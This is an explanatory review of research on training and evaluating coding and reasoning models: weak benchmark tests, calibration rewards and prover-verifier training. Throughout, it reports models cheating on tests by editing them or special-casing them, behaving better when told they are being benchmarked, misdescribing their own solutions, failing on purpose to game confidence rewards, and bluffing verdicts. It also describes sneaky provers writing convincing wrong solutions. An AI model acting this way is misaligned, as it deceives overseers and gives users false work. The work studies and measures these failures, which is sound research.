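Audits usually report the share of passing programs that are wrong, which depends on how often the model writes correct programs as well as on the tests. Suppose a test suite accepts every correct program and 10% of wrong ones. If 20 of 100 programs are correct, 28 pass and 8 of those (29%) are wrong. If 80 are correct, 82 pass and 2 (2%) are wrong.

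Early benchmarks had weak tests. For the 2022 paper on AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, DeepMind researchers checked samples of passing programs by hand. They estimated that 60% were wrong on APPS, the benchmark Wen and colleagues later used, and 30% on HumanEval, a set of short Python functions. Their model had thousands of attempts at each APPS problem, so wrong programs had many chances to pass. A year later, the EvalPlus project expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, which lowered pass@k scores by up to 19.3–28.9%, according to *Checking the Checkers*.

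The main recent audits concern SWE-bench, a benchmark in which models try to fix real problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A patch, or proposed change to the code, passes if the tests for that fix succeed and the tests that already worked still do. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 of these tasks, which software engineers selected in 2024 after trying to remove unfair ones.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for about half of the 500 tasks. They used a language model to write tests for relevant lines of code that the original tests never ran. They also had it write subtly wrong patches that the original tests accepted, and added tests to catch those patches. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed the original tests (2,184 of 11,041). The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. If both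 sets of tests were right whenever they rejected a patch, that system had failed 37.8% of the tasks, and the original tests had missed 44% of those failures.

In one task, a patch for a database tool in Django, a framework for building websites, had to pass a password to another program by a method that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so it accepted 25 patches that would fail on a numeric one. Whether those patches are wrong is debatable, because Yu, Cao and colleagues' summary of the task doesn't mention numeric passwords. A similar problem arose with MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. *Checking the Checkers* reports that the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that extended tests rejected, but only about half of those programs were wrong on inspection. The 19.78% may therefore include some acceptable patches, although even the stronger tests must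 miss some bad ones.

SWE-bench can also miss damage to other parts of a project. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed along with their fix. A patch can therefore pass even if it breaks something that only other test files check.

Another way to audit a test suite is to search for wrong patches that it accepts. *Checking the Checkers* describes an automated attacker that found such a patch for 18.4% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt, and for 28.5% when it could keep trying. Weak tests are also a problem for training, since the attacker succeeded on at least 25% of tasks in R2E-Gym, a collection of programming environments for training models.

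Tests can also reject correct code. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required particular implementation details. For example, one test imported a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never mentioned, so a working fix with a different function name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out. OpenAI had picked tasks that were likely to be flawed, but the flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

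OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or task descriptions from memory. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended the harder SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation because about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken too. According to human reviewers, the main fault in 9.4% of tasks was that the tests let incomplete fixes pass. An AI-assisted review put that figure at 4.1%.

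Adding tests to catch incorrect code can cause correct code to be rejected. *Checking the Checkers* describes an audit in which language models wrote new tests to repair weak suites, but 61.9% of the time the new tests were defective and rejected a patch known to be correct.

### What models learn from tests

Rewarding a model for passing tests can make it write better programs, incorrect programs that pass because the tests are weak, or programs that cheat. The same reward can produce all three because it depends only on whether the tests pass.

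In the 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues, training on the full test suite made more of the model's programs correct, while training on two easy tests mostly made people accept more incorrect ones.

Weak tests do not always have such a strong effect. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* used the original MBPP tests as the reward and found no growth in such errors during training. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the weak tests inflated that experiment's training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20. The researchers could also predict which tasks would reward wrong code by checking 16 sample programs for each. Repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly given reward. The result may differ from the 2024 one because the faults in MBPP were scattered, which made them harder for a model to exploit consistently.

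Cheating does more damage, because one trick can work on many tasks. Khalifa and Khan (2026) studied it in *Countdown-Code*, using a number puzzle in which the model could overwrite the tests that scored it. They could check the arithmetic separately, so they always knew whether a passing solution was correct. *Checking the Checkers* reports that two of eight models learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone. In another set of runs, six models first learned to imitate solutions from another model, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real accuracy collapsed. The other four cheated little or not at all.

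The examples of cheating were so rare that a developer could easily overlook them. Tests couldn't filter them out either, because the cheating solutions passed. Selecting examples with correct arithmetic did remove the inherited cheating.

A model may also return to cheating after giving it up. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment by Wu and Tang in which a model tried to change its evaluator, failed, and stopped trying for a while. It later found a method that worked and eventually cheated 99.9% of the time, while solving only 1.2% of the programming problems. This happened most readily when the model had few chances to earn the reward honestly.

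### How often do models cheat on tests?

Cheating is hard to count on ordinary tasks because a program may pass the tests without cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by making the tests contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, they changed one expected output. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added another that required a different result. No program that follows the task can pass either version, so every pass counts as cheating. They instructed models to stop and point out faulty tests, and not to edit them.

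OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. The conflicting tasks give clearer evidence of cheating, because a model might take the single altered test in a one-off task as a clarification of the task. GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly cheated by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, including writing programs that detected a test and handled it differently.

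These rates don't show how often the models cheat on tasks they can solve honestly. They also depend heavily on the working conditions:

- *Instructions.* On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions but 1% under strict ones. OpenAI's o3 went from more than 85% to 33%.
- *A way out.* Letting models stop and ask for human help lowered GPT-5's rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.
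- *Repeated attempts.* Allowing several submissions, with feedback on failed tests, raised the average rate across models from 33% to 38%. It also raised honest success on the original tasks from 80% to 83%.
- *Access to the tests.* Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero but also made models worse at the original tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance and prevented editing, but other forms of cheating remained.

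Developers can also use a language model to look for cheating. In *ImpossibleBench*, such monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on the contest problems but only 42–65% on the more complex SWE-bench tasks. In *EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025), a language-model judge detected clear cases very well, and running extra, hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Later models appear to cheat less, although their developers use different tests. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, cheated on 37.5% of impossible programming problems, or 20% when the prompt discouraged it. The figures for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%. These results come from *Reward Hacking*, a summary of evaluations from one of Anthropic's system cards (the reports it publishes with new models). By September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 put the model's rate of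 successful cheating in training at or near the lowest of any recent model, but its summary gave no percentage.

An outside test of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 in November found a further drop in cheating. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used tasks designed to encourage shortcuts. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5. But in one task, its rate fell from 34% to 7% when a sentence in the prompt mentioned that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2 behaves better when it detects that it is being tested, benchmark results may understate how often it cheats in normal use. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flaw in an ordinary programming benchmark and sometimes described its own solutions falsely. peralice spent only a couple of days on these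 tests and calls the results very tentative.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports how often models given difficult or impossible tasks went beyond the target they had permission to work on. The rate was 0% for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model could score 0% on this evaluation and still cheat on its tests.

Learning to exploit tests can also lead to other misconduct. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks during training also misbehaved in unrelated evaluations. When the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models, most learned to cheat, but other misconduct did not rise consistently. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tried to prevent the misconduct from spreading by first training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented such cheating as compatible with good behaviour, but it still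 spread. Anthropic had a related problem when some of its computer-use tasks accidentally rewarded a model for guessing login credentials, and similar behaviour appeared in other computer-use tasks. It removed the faulty tasks from later training runs.

### Would people accept code that passes?

Tests check what a program does, but the people who maintain software also have to read and change its code. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, has compared test results with human judgements in two studies.

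In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. It couldn't see the tests that would score it, and it passed them 38% of the time. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and judged that none was ready to merge into the project. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own. Three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and two had other faults in code quality. One did not do its main job correctly. The researchers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each passing solution, about a third of the time the original developers had needed for a whole task.

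The larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), used reviewers who decide what enters a project. Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the SWE-bench tests. The patches covered 95 tasks and came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged. They did not know who or what had written each patch.

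The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions were noisy or their standards had changed. To allow for this, METR divided the AI models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a rate of 34%, for example, would become 50%. Even with this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Across all tasks, the adjusted merge rate was on average 24.2 percentage points below the test score, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment.

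Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches:

- The patch did not properly solve the problem.
- It broke other code.
- The code was of poor quality, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions.

The first two are errors that tests should catch, but code can be of poor quality and still work. Training with more tests would therefore help with the first two and do little for the third. The reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers more often found that its passing patches failed to solve the problem. The improvement from Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet was mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Claude models. Since the developers don't fully disclose how they train their models, these comparisons can't show how much of any problem came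 from rewarding models for passing tests.

The comparison with human patches is also somewhat unfair to the models, because people had usually revised their patches after feedback, while each model had one attempt. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems, and the results may not apply to newer models. On the other hand, METR told maintainers to ignore missing tests, a common fault in the first study.

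Both studies addressed a broader question than Wen and colleagues did in 2024. Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged only whether short programs were correct. After the model was trained on all the tests, the evaluators became more confident in their verdicts and better calibrated. METR's maintainers judged whether code was fit to use, which also depends on how easy it is to read and how well it fits the project. Training a model to pass tests doesn't reward either quality, so it could make people better at judging correctness without making them more willing to accept the code.

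The weak tests in APPS also make the 2024 result less certain, because Wen and colleagues used the full test suite both to train the model and to decide whether the evaluators were right. Suppose evaluators accept 50 programs and 45 pass every official test. Their acceptances look 90% accurate, but if 10 of those 45 programs contain errors that the tests missed, the true figure is 70%. Training on the full suite could make such programs more common, just as training on two tests favoured programs that passed only the easy tests.

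The problems Wen and colleagues used had 34 tests on average, compared with about 21 in APPS as a whole, and their model did not get thousands of attempts at each. The share of passing programs that were wrong was therefore probably well below AlphaCode's 60%. Running stronger tests on the same programs would show how much of the improvement in calibration was real, without anyone having to judge the programs again.

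## What does a correctness reward do to the model's own confidence?

In the 2024 programming experiment, evaluators' confidence in their own verdicts became better calibrated once the model had trained on correctness. A model can also express how confident it is in its answers, by giving a percentage or by declining to answer. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else doesn't depend on the percentage, and it gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

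### Why guessing pays

If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, a 0/1 reward gives it p on average for answering and 0 for saying "I don't know", so guessing has the higher expected reward whenever p is above 0. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected reward of about 1/365. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument mainly about benchmarks. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for admitting ignorance. The same arithmetic applies to RLVR, where the grade is the training reward.

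A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs k points, answering earns p − (1 − p)k on average, which is above zero only when p/(1 − p) is greater than k. To make abstaining the better choice whenever p is below a threshold t, the penalty must therefore be

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% a penalty of 3 (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake), and a threshold of 90% a penalty of 9. With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 70% likely to be right earns −0.2 on average, and one that is 80% likely to be right earns +0.2.

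Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in each question, so that one model can be tested at several thresholds. They call a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers when its chance of being right is above the stated threshold and abstains otherwise. Examiners can test this by comparing error rates across thresholds, without asking the model for percentages.

If the guessing argument is right, models trained on a 0/1 reward will abstain less. We can't infer from it what will happen to their stated confidence percentages, because those have no effect on the reward.

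### Confidence before and after training

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics using GRPO with a correctness reward. The model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance in its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so right and wrong answers ended up with almost the same confidence.

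They measured the damage with a variant of the expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by bin size. If a model gives 80 answers at 95% confidence, of which 75% are right, and 20 answers at 60% confidence, of which 70% are right, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.18. The variant, positive calibration error, counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, so it would be 0.16. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.312 to 0.362 during training. This is a modest change on a small test, which consisted of the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME with eight attempts at each.

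Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, got a more complicated result with Qwen2.5-7B. They trained it on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They then asked the model to state its confidence, which it had not been trained to do.

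On HotpotQA, RLVR lowered the ECE from 0.53 to 0.37, but on six other datasets the average ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. According to the paper's abstract, ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration, but by this measure calibration worsened only on the other datasets.

The improvement on HotpotQA came from accuracy, which rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, not from more careful statements of confidence. After training, the Brier score was 0.37, equal to the share of wrong answers, which is what a model would score if it claimed 100% confidence every time. On the other datasets, 46% of answers were wrong and the Brier score was also 0.46. Confidence was no higher on right answers than on wrong ones, with an AUROC (the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one) of 0.50. ECE can therefore fall even when a model's confidence no longer helps distinguish right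 answers from wrong ones.

### Questions that have no answer

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) tests whether models still decline to answer when a problem can't be solved. The researchers had o3-mini alter competition problems to make them unsolvable. One original problem describes consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, gives the average that remains after one is erased, and asks for the erased number. The altered version doesn't say that the numbers start at 1, so many answers are possible. A model trained in the usual way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

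Every question came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but all four models tested refused less often after training. On a set of unanswerable word problems labelled by people, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the time before training and 8% afterwards.

Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only a refusal earned the reward. The same model refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems, and its accuracy on GSM8K was 85% instead of 90%. The smallest model refused only 4% with the 10% mixture and needed a mixture with 30% unanswerable problems to learn to refuse them.

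Refusals of unanswerable factual questions rose too, from 9% to 99% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although the added training problems were all mathematical. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had learned the limits of its knowledge. But all their answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would have scored just as well on these tests.

The modified reward also leaves some incentive to guess. Let q be the chance that a question is unanswerable, and p the chance that the model answers correctly if it is answerable. The expected reward is q for refusing and (1 − q)p for answering, so refusing is better when q is above p/(1 + p). For a hard question with p = 0.2, this threshold is one sixth. If the question certainly has an answer, refusing earns no reward, so guessing is still better. The training therefore rewards a model for spotting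 unanswerable questions, but not for saying that it can't solve an answerable one.

### Why finished reasoning models can look better

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reached a more favourable conclusion by comparing finished models. Across six reasoning models and six datasets, the reasoning models' stated confidence was better calibrated than that of the corresponding non-reasoning models in 33 of 36 cases. On trivia questions, for example, GLM-Z1 had an ECE of 0.029, compared with 0.084 for GLM-4, at nearly the same accuracy.

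The researchers credit "slow thinking", in which a model tries alternatives, checks itself and backtracks. Calibration improved as the reasoning went on, and got worse when they removed these behaviours from the text. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when prompts showed them examples of slow thinking.

The paper's two main tables give identical results on every measure for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, so one set of figures seems to be an error. If one set is a copy of the other, six of the 36 comparisons are unreliable, including the most useful one, between the thinking and non-thinking modes of a single model.

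The remaining evidence doesn't contradict the training experiments, because the finished models differ in more than their reward. R1-Distill-Qwen, for example, learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. Correctness training may raise a model's confidence, while the longer reasoning that often comes with it may give the model more opportunities to take uncertainty into account. Instructions to reason about uncertainty slightly improved the calibration of the RLVR model that Damani and colleagues trained, reducing its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA and from 0.46 to 0.39 elsewhere.

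### Adding confidence to the reward

A more direct remedy is to reward accurate confidence. Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence c, and the reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

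$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - \big[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\big] = p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when c = p, so honest confidence gives the highest average reward, p². Since p² grows with p, the model also maximizes its reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With p = 0.6, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36. Claiming certainty gives 1 when right and −1 when wrong, which averages 0.20.

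RLCR teaches a model to guess and report low confidence rather than abstain. If an answer has a 10% chance of being right and the model states 10% confidence, it earns an average reward of 0.01, while a refusal that counts as wrong earns at most 0. The user then decides whether 10% is good enough.

The table compares RLCR with ordinary RLVR and with a second model trained to estimate whether the RLVR model's answers are right.

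| | RLVR | RLVR with a separate confidence model | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| ECE on HotpotQA | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| AUROC on HotpotQA | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy on six other datasets | 53.9% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| ECE on six other datasets | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| AUROC on six other datasets | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |

In a separate run on mathematics, RLCR had an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for RLVR, at almost the same accuracy. The separate confidence model did nearly as well on familiar questions, but it requires running two large models. An ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still high.

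The correctness term z is essential because, without it, the model can do better by failing on purpose. With the Brier penalty alone, an answer with p = 0.6 and honest confidence earns −0.24 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls this confidence reward hacking and finds that it can occur on practical datasets. Keeping z doesn't always prevent it. If the penalty is the logarithmic loss instead of the Brier score, an answer with honest confidence earns less than zero on average whenever p is below about 0.65. Doubling the Brier penalty has the same effect when p is below 0.5.

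Tan and colleagues also show that RLCR and the penalty for wrong answers are closely related. Suppose an exam has a random threshold t, counts the model as answering only if its stated confidence is above t, and deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t has density 2(1 − t), which favours low thresholds, the average score is exactly the RLCR reward. Stating an honest percentage is then the same as deciding correctly whether to answer at every possible threshold.

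### Does better confidence cost accuracy?

Damani and colleagues found that RLCR caused almost no loss of accuracy. But in Ma and colleagues' experiments on five mathematics benchmarks, RLCR was about 4.3% less accurate than their own method, which was as accurate as ordinary GRPO.

They argue that the two goals conflict during training. If an overconfident model's more confident responses are also more often right, training can lower its average confidence by making those responses less likely, but this makes right answers less likely too. This is compatible with the proof for RLCR, which concerns the best possible behaviour and not how training reaches it. In principle, a model can also avoid the conflict by writing the same answer and following it with a lower confidence score.

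Their method, DCPO, uses this. It rewards the reasoning and answer for correctness and the confidence statement for calibration, and each reward changes only the probabilities of its own part of the text. The confidence target combines the response's correctness with its whole group's accuracy, which is less noisy than a single right or wrong verdict. DCPO lowered the ECE from 0.435 in the untrained Qwen3-8B to 0.128.

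Two later papers attribute the problem to how models produce their confidence scores. Wang and colleagues found that, before reinforcement learning, three models gave confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of their responses. Training can reinforce only the scores a model produces, so it rarely reinforces low ones, even when they would have earned a higher reward. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the ECE fell, but confidence scores didn't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than before. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

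Their remedy is a round of imitation training before reinforcement learning, using targets spread evenly over the whole range. The target for each response is halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's correctness. If the model solves a question 30% of the time, right responses get a target of 65% and wrong ones 15%, so the average target is still 30%. The extra training improved both calibration and discrimination for all five reinforcement learning methods they tried, with similar accuracy.

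Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, stop sampling the number as text. They reserve two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and calculate confidence from the model's probabilities for them:

$$c = \frac{\pi(\text{high})}{\pi(\text{high}) + \pi(\text{low})}$$

If the probabilities are 0.06 and 0.02, confidence is 75%. Because c varies smoothly with the model's parameters, training can adjust it directly, without the model first having to generate a better number. The method also gives more weight to responses whose outcome differed most from the calculated confidence. In both mathematics and programming, it had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods compared, so a loss of accuracy doesn't seem inevitable. However, the confidence figure isn't part of the model's ordinary text, so a developer has to show it to users separately.

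In *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the model predicts whether each response will succeed, and a response gets double weight in training if the prediction is wrong. The method does not reward calibration directly. By the end of training, 23.9% of predicted successes on science questions were failures, compared with 34.2% under the original method, and accuracy was slightly higher. The benefit was less clear on tool-use tasks, where the figure was 33.6% with this weighting and 36.3% when the extra weight went to randomly chosen responses.

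### When a checked reward teaches a model to bluff

Some training setups reward models for claims that the checker can't confirm. A test can confirm that a program is buggy if the model supplies an input on which it fails, but no set of tests can confirm that a program is correct. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies what happens when a model is rewarded for both kinds of verdict.

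Their reward pays b whenever the model calls a program correct. It pays r for calling a program buggy, but only if the model also gives an input that exposes the bug. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt to find the bug succeeds with probability p and so earns pr on average. GRPO reinforces whichever does better than the group average, so honesty should survive when

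$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1$$

Suppose r = 1 and b = 0.6. If the model finds the bug in 70% of its attempts, honest attempts earn 0.7 on average and training favours them. If it finds the bug in only half, honest attempts earn 0.5 on average and training favours the bluff, even though the checker judges every bug report correctly.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven settings, using small models on logic puzzles, Python programs and school mathematics. They define collapse as 20% honest verdicts or fewer. No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, while most runs with a ratio well below 1 did. Three complications affected the runs in between and those far above 1.

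The checker rewards only successful attempts, so attempts improve and p rises during training. In four runs on the easier logic puzzles that started at a ratio of 0.95, bluffing spread at first. Then p rose from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1, and all four runs recovered to between 68% and 85% honest. Control runs rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. Every control run that started at a ratio below 1 collapsed, because random rewards don't favour better attempts.

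Rewarding the model for calling correct programs "correct" also makes it more likely to call buggy programs "correct". Honesty can therefore fall at first even when the ratio is above 1. At a ratio of 1.25, the honesty of both programming models fell nearly to zero and was still recovering when training ended.

*Too large a reward causes false alarms.* At a ratio of 3, the share of correct programs that the models recognised had fallen from 80% to 45% for one model and from 74% to 52% for the other by the end of training.

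The researchers suggest starting with a large reward for honest verdicts and cutting it once p has risen. On the harder logic puzzles, a model first trained only on verified answers stayed at least 67% honest in three runs. Without that earlier training, the model was between 20% and 47% honest under the same reward.

In the school mathematics setting, the reward doesn't check whether "I don't know" is true. The model received 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty for a wrong answer, as Kalai and colleagues propose for benchmarks. It was right 70% of the time when it answered, which puts the predicted limit at a penalty of about 2.3. With a penalty of about 3, it kept answering. With a penalty of about 9, which makes answering worthwhile only above 90% confidence, it ended up answering at most 3% of the problems. An ideal model would still have answered the easy ones, but updates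 from hard questions also made this model more likely to abstain on easy ones. A penalty that works well in a benchmark can therefore be too harsh for training.

The models that collapsed on the logic puzzles could still distinguish true from false. Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a probe to the activations of the easier-puzzle model before reinforcement learning. In ten models that later collapsed, the same probe ranked true cases above false ones 92–99% of the time. The researchers therefore call the behaviour bluffing, not ignorance.

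These experiments used models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and most of the limits are based on one or two runs. The researchers left out GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, and including it would move the threshold. They deliberately rewarded unverified verdicts, so the results apply mainly to rewards that give credit for abstaining, partial work, or passing tests that miss bugs.

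### From the model's confidence to the reader's

A well-calibrated model doesn't guarantee well-calibrated human evaluators. In the 2024 programming task, people saw only code, so their better calibration can't have come from percentages supplied by the model. If people adopted the model's stated confidence as their own, their calibration would depend on the model's. A reader who trusted the RLVR model's near-certainty on HotpotQA would be overconfident by about 37 points, while one who trusted RLCR's percentages would be off by about 3.

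People don't necessarily use the number that way. Ma and colleagues warn that overconfident models can mislead users, but they compared confidence with answer keys, not with people's decisions. The studies with people didn't test the effect of a confidence figure alone. Park, Deng and colleagues varied the tone of the reasoning, and Jain, Bridgers and colleagues showed an assistant's confidence together with its evidence and verdict.

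## Can a model be trained to be both correct and easy to check?

Kirchner and colleagues found that rewarding a model only for right answers made its solutions unintelligible, so they looked for a reward that would keep them readable. Their method, checkability training, adds a much smaller model, the verifier, which judges whether each solution is correct. They hoped that solutions a weak model could check would also be easier for people to check. But a strong model rewarded for convincing a weak one may learn to fool it, so the method also trains the verifier on wrong solutions that the strong model has written to be convincing.

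### Helpful and sneaky solutions

The strong model, called the prover, plays two roles. In the helpful role, it tries to write correct solutions that the verifier will accept. In the sneaky role, it is prompted to include a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and it tries to get the verifier to accept the wrong solution.

Two conditions describe the ideal outcome. Let c(x, z) be 1 if solution z gives the right answer to problem x and 0 otherwise, and let v(x, z) be the verifier's verdict, where 1 means certain acceptance. *Completeness* means that the helpful prover h is always right and the verifier always accepts its solutions:

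$$c(x,h(x)) = v(x,h(x)) = 1 \quad \text{for every problem } x$$

*Soundness* means that no prover s from the same family of models can get a wrong solution past the verifier:

$$c(x,s(x)) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; v(x,s(x)) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x \text{ and } s$$

A verifier that accepted every solution could meet the first condition, completeness, but not the second, soundness. One that rejected every solution would meet only the second. If the verifier were a person, each failure of soundness would be a human false positive. Kirchner and colleagues aimed only for approximate versions of both conditions, since neither people nor language models check solutions perfectly.

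They trained both models on grade-school math problems with known answers, using separate halves of the data. Each round had three steps:

1. The verifier learned to score right solutions above wrong ones. Its examples were half right and half wrong. They came from the starting model and, in later rounds, from earlier provers too.
2. The prover trained against that verifier with PPO, taking the helpful or the sneaky role at random.
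3. The new prover's solutions joined the verifier's examples, and both models went back to their original parameters for the next round.

The most successful reward compares the verifier's score for each solution with the average score V̄ for a batch of solutions to the same problem in the same role. If V′ = V − V̄, the helpful prover's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if the answer is right and } V' > 0 \\ -V' & \text{if the answer is wrong and } V' > 0 \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

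The sneaky prover gets the same reward with "right" and "wrong" swapped. Suppose the verifier gives four solutions from the helpful prover scores of 2.0, 1.4, 0.6 and 0, which average 1.

| Verifier's score | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| 1.4 | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

A wrong solution that scores 1.4 loses less than a right one that scores 0.6. Kirchner and colleagues chose this deliberately, to put being convincing ahead of being right. They also tried putting correctness first, giving the helpful prover the verifier's score for right solutions and a flat −2 for wrong ones, but training went worse. The two roles developed such different styles that a very small classifier could tell their solutions apart, so the verifier could probably succeed by recognising the style instead of finding the error.

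The verifier's size also mattered. Training worked when the verifier had between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's pretraining compute. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions turned into rambling nonsense. With a verifier as large as the prover, accuracy was high but the solutions were hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier similar to itself, though they couldn't rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

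### What people could check afterwards

Early sneaky solutions were often absurd. In one, the model was supposed to work out how many of 120 glasses of lemonade were left after 60% were sold, but it speculated about the seller's relatives instead. In a later one, it calculated what two flatmates would pay to paint 1,150 square feet when a gallon covers 400. Every step read normally, but the model gave 1,150/400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it concluded that they needed four gallons instead of three and would pay $100 each instead of $75. When GPT-4 rated the validity of small pieces of the sneaky solutions, the average rating rose over the rounds, but the worst piece in each solution still got a very low rating.

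The verifiers also became harder to fool. When Kirchner and colleagues trained new provers solely to fool them, the provers took longer to succeed against verifiers from later rounds.

The main test with people was part of the same 45-second study that showed the decline under correctness training. It collected 15,983 judgements from 75 contractors, again on a balanced mix of right and wrong solutions. Over the rounds, contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the starting model's, although the helpful prover was much more accurate than the starting model.

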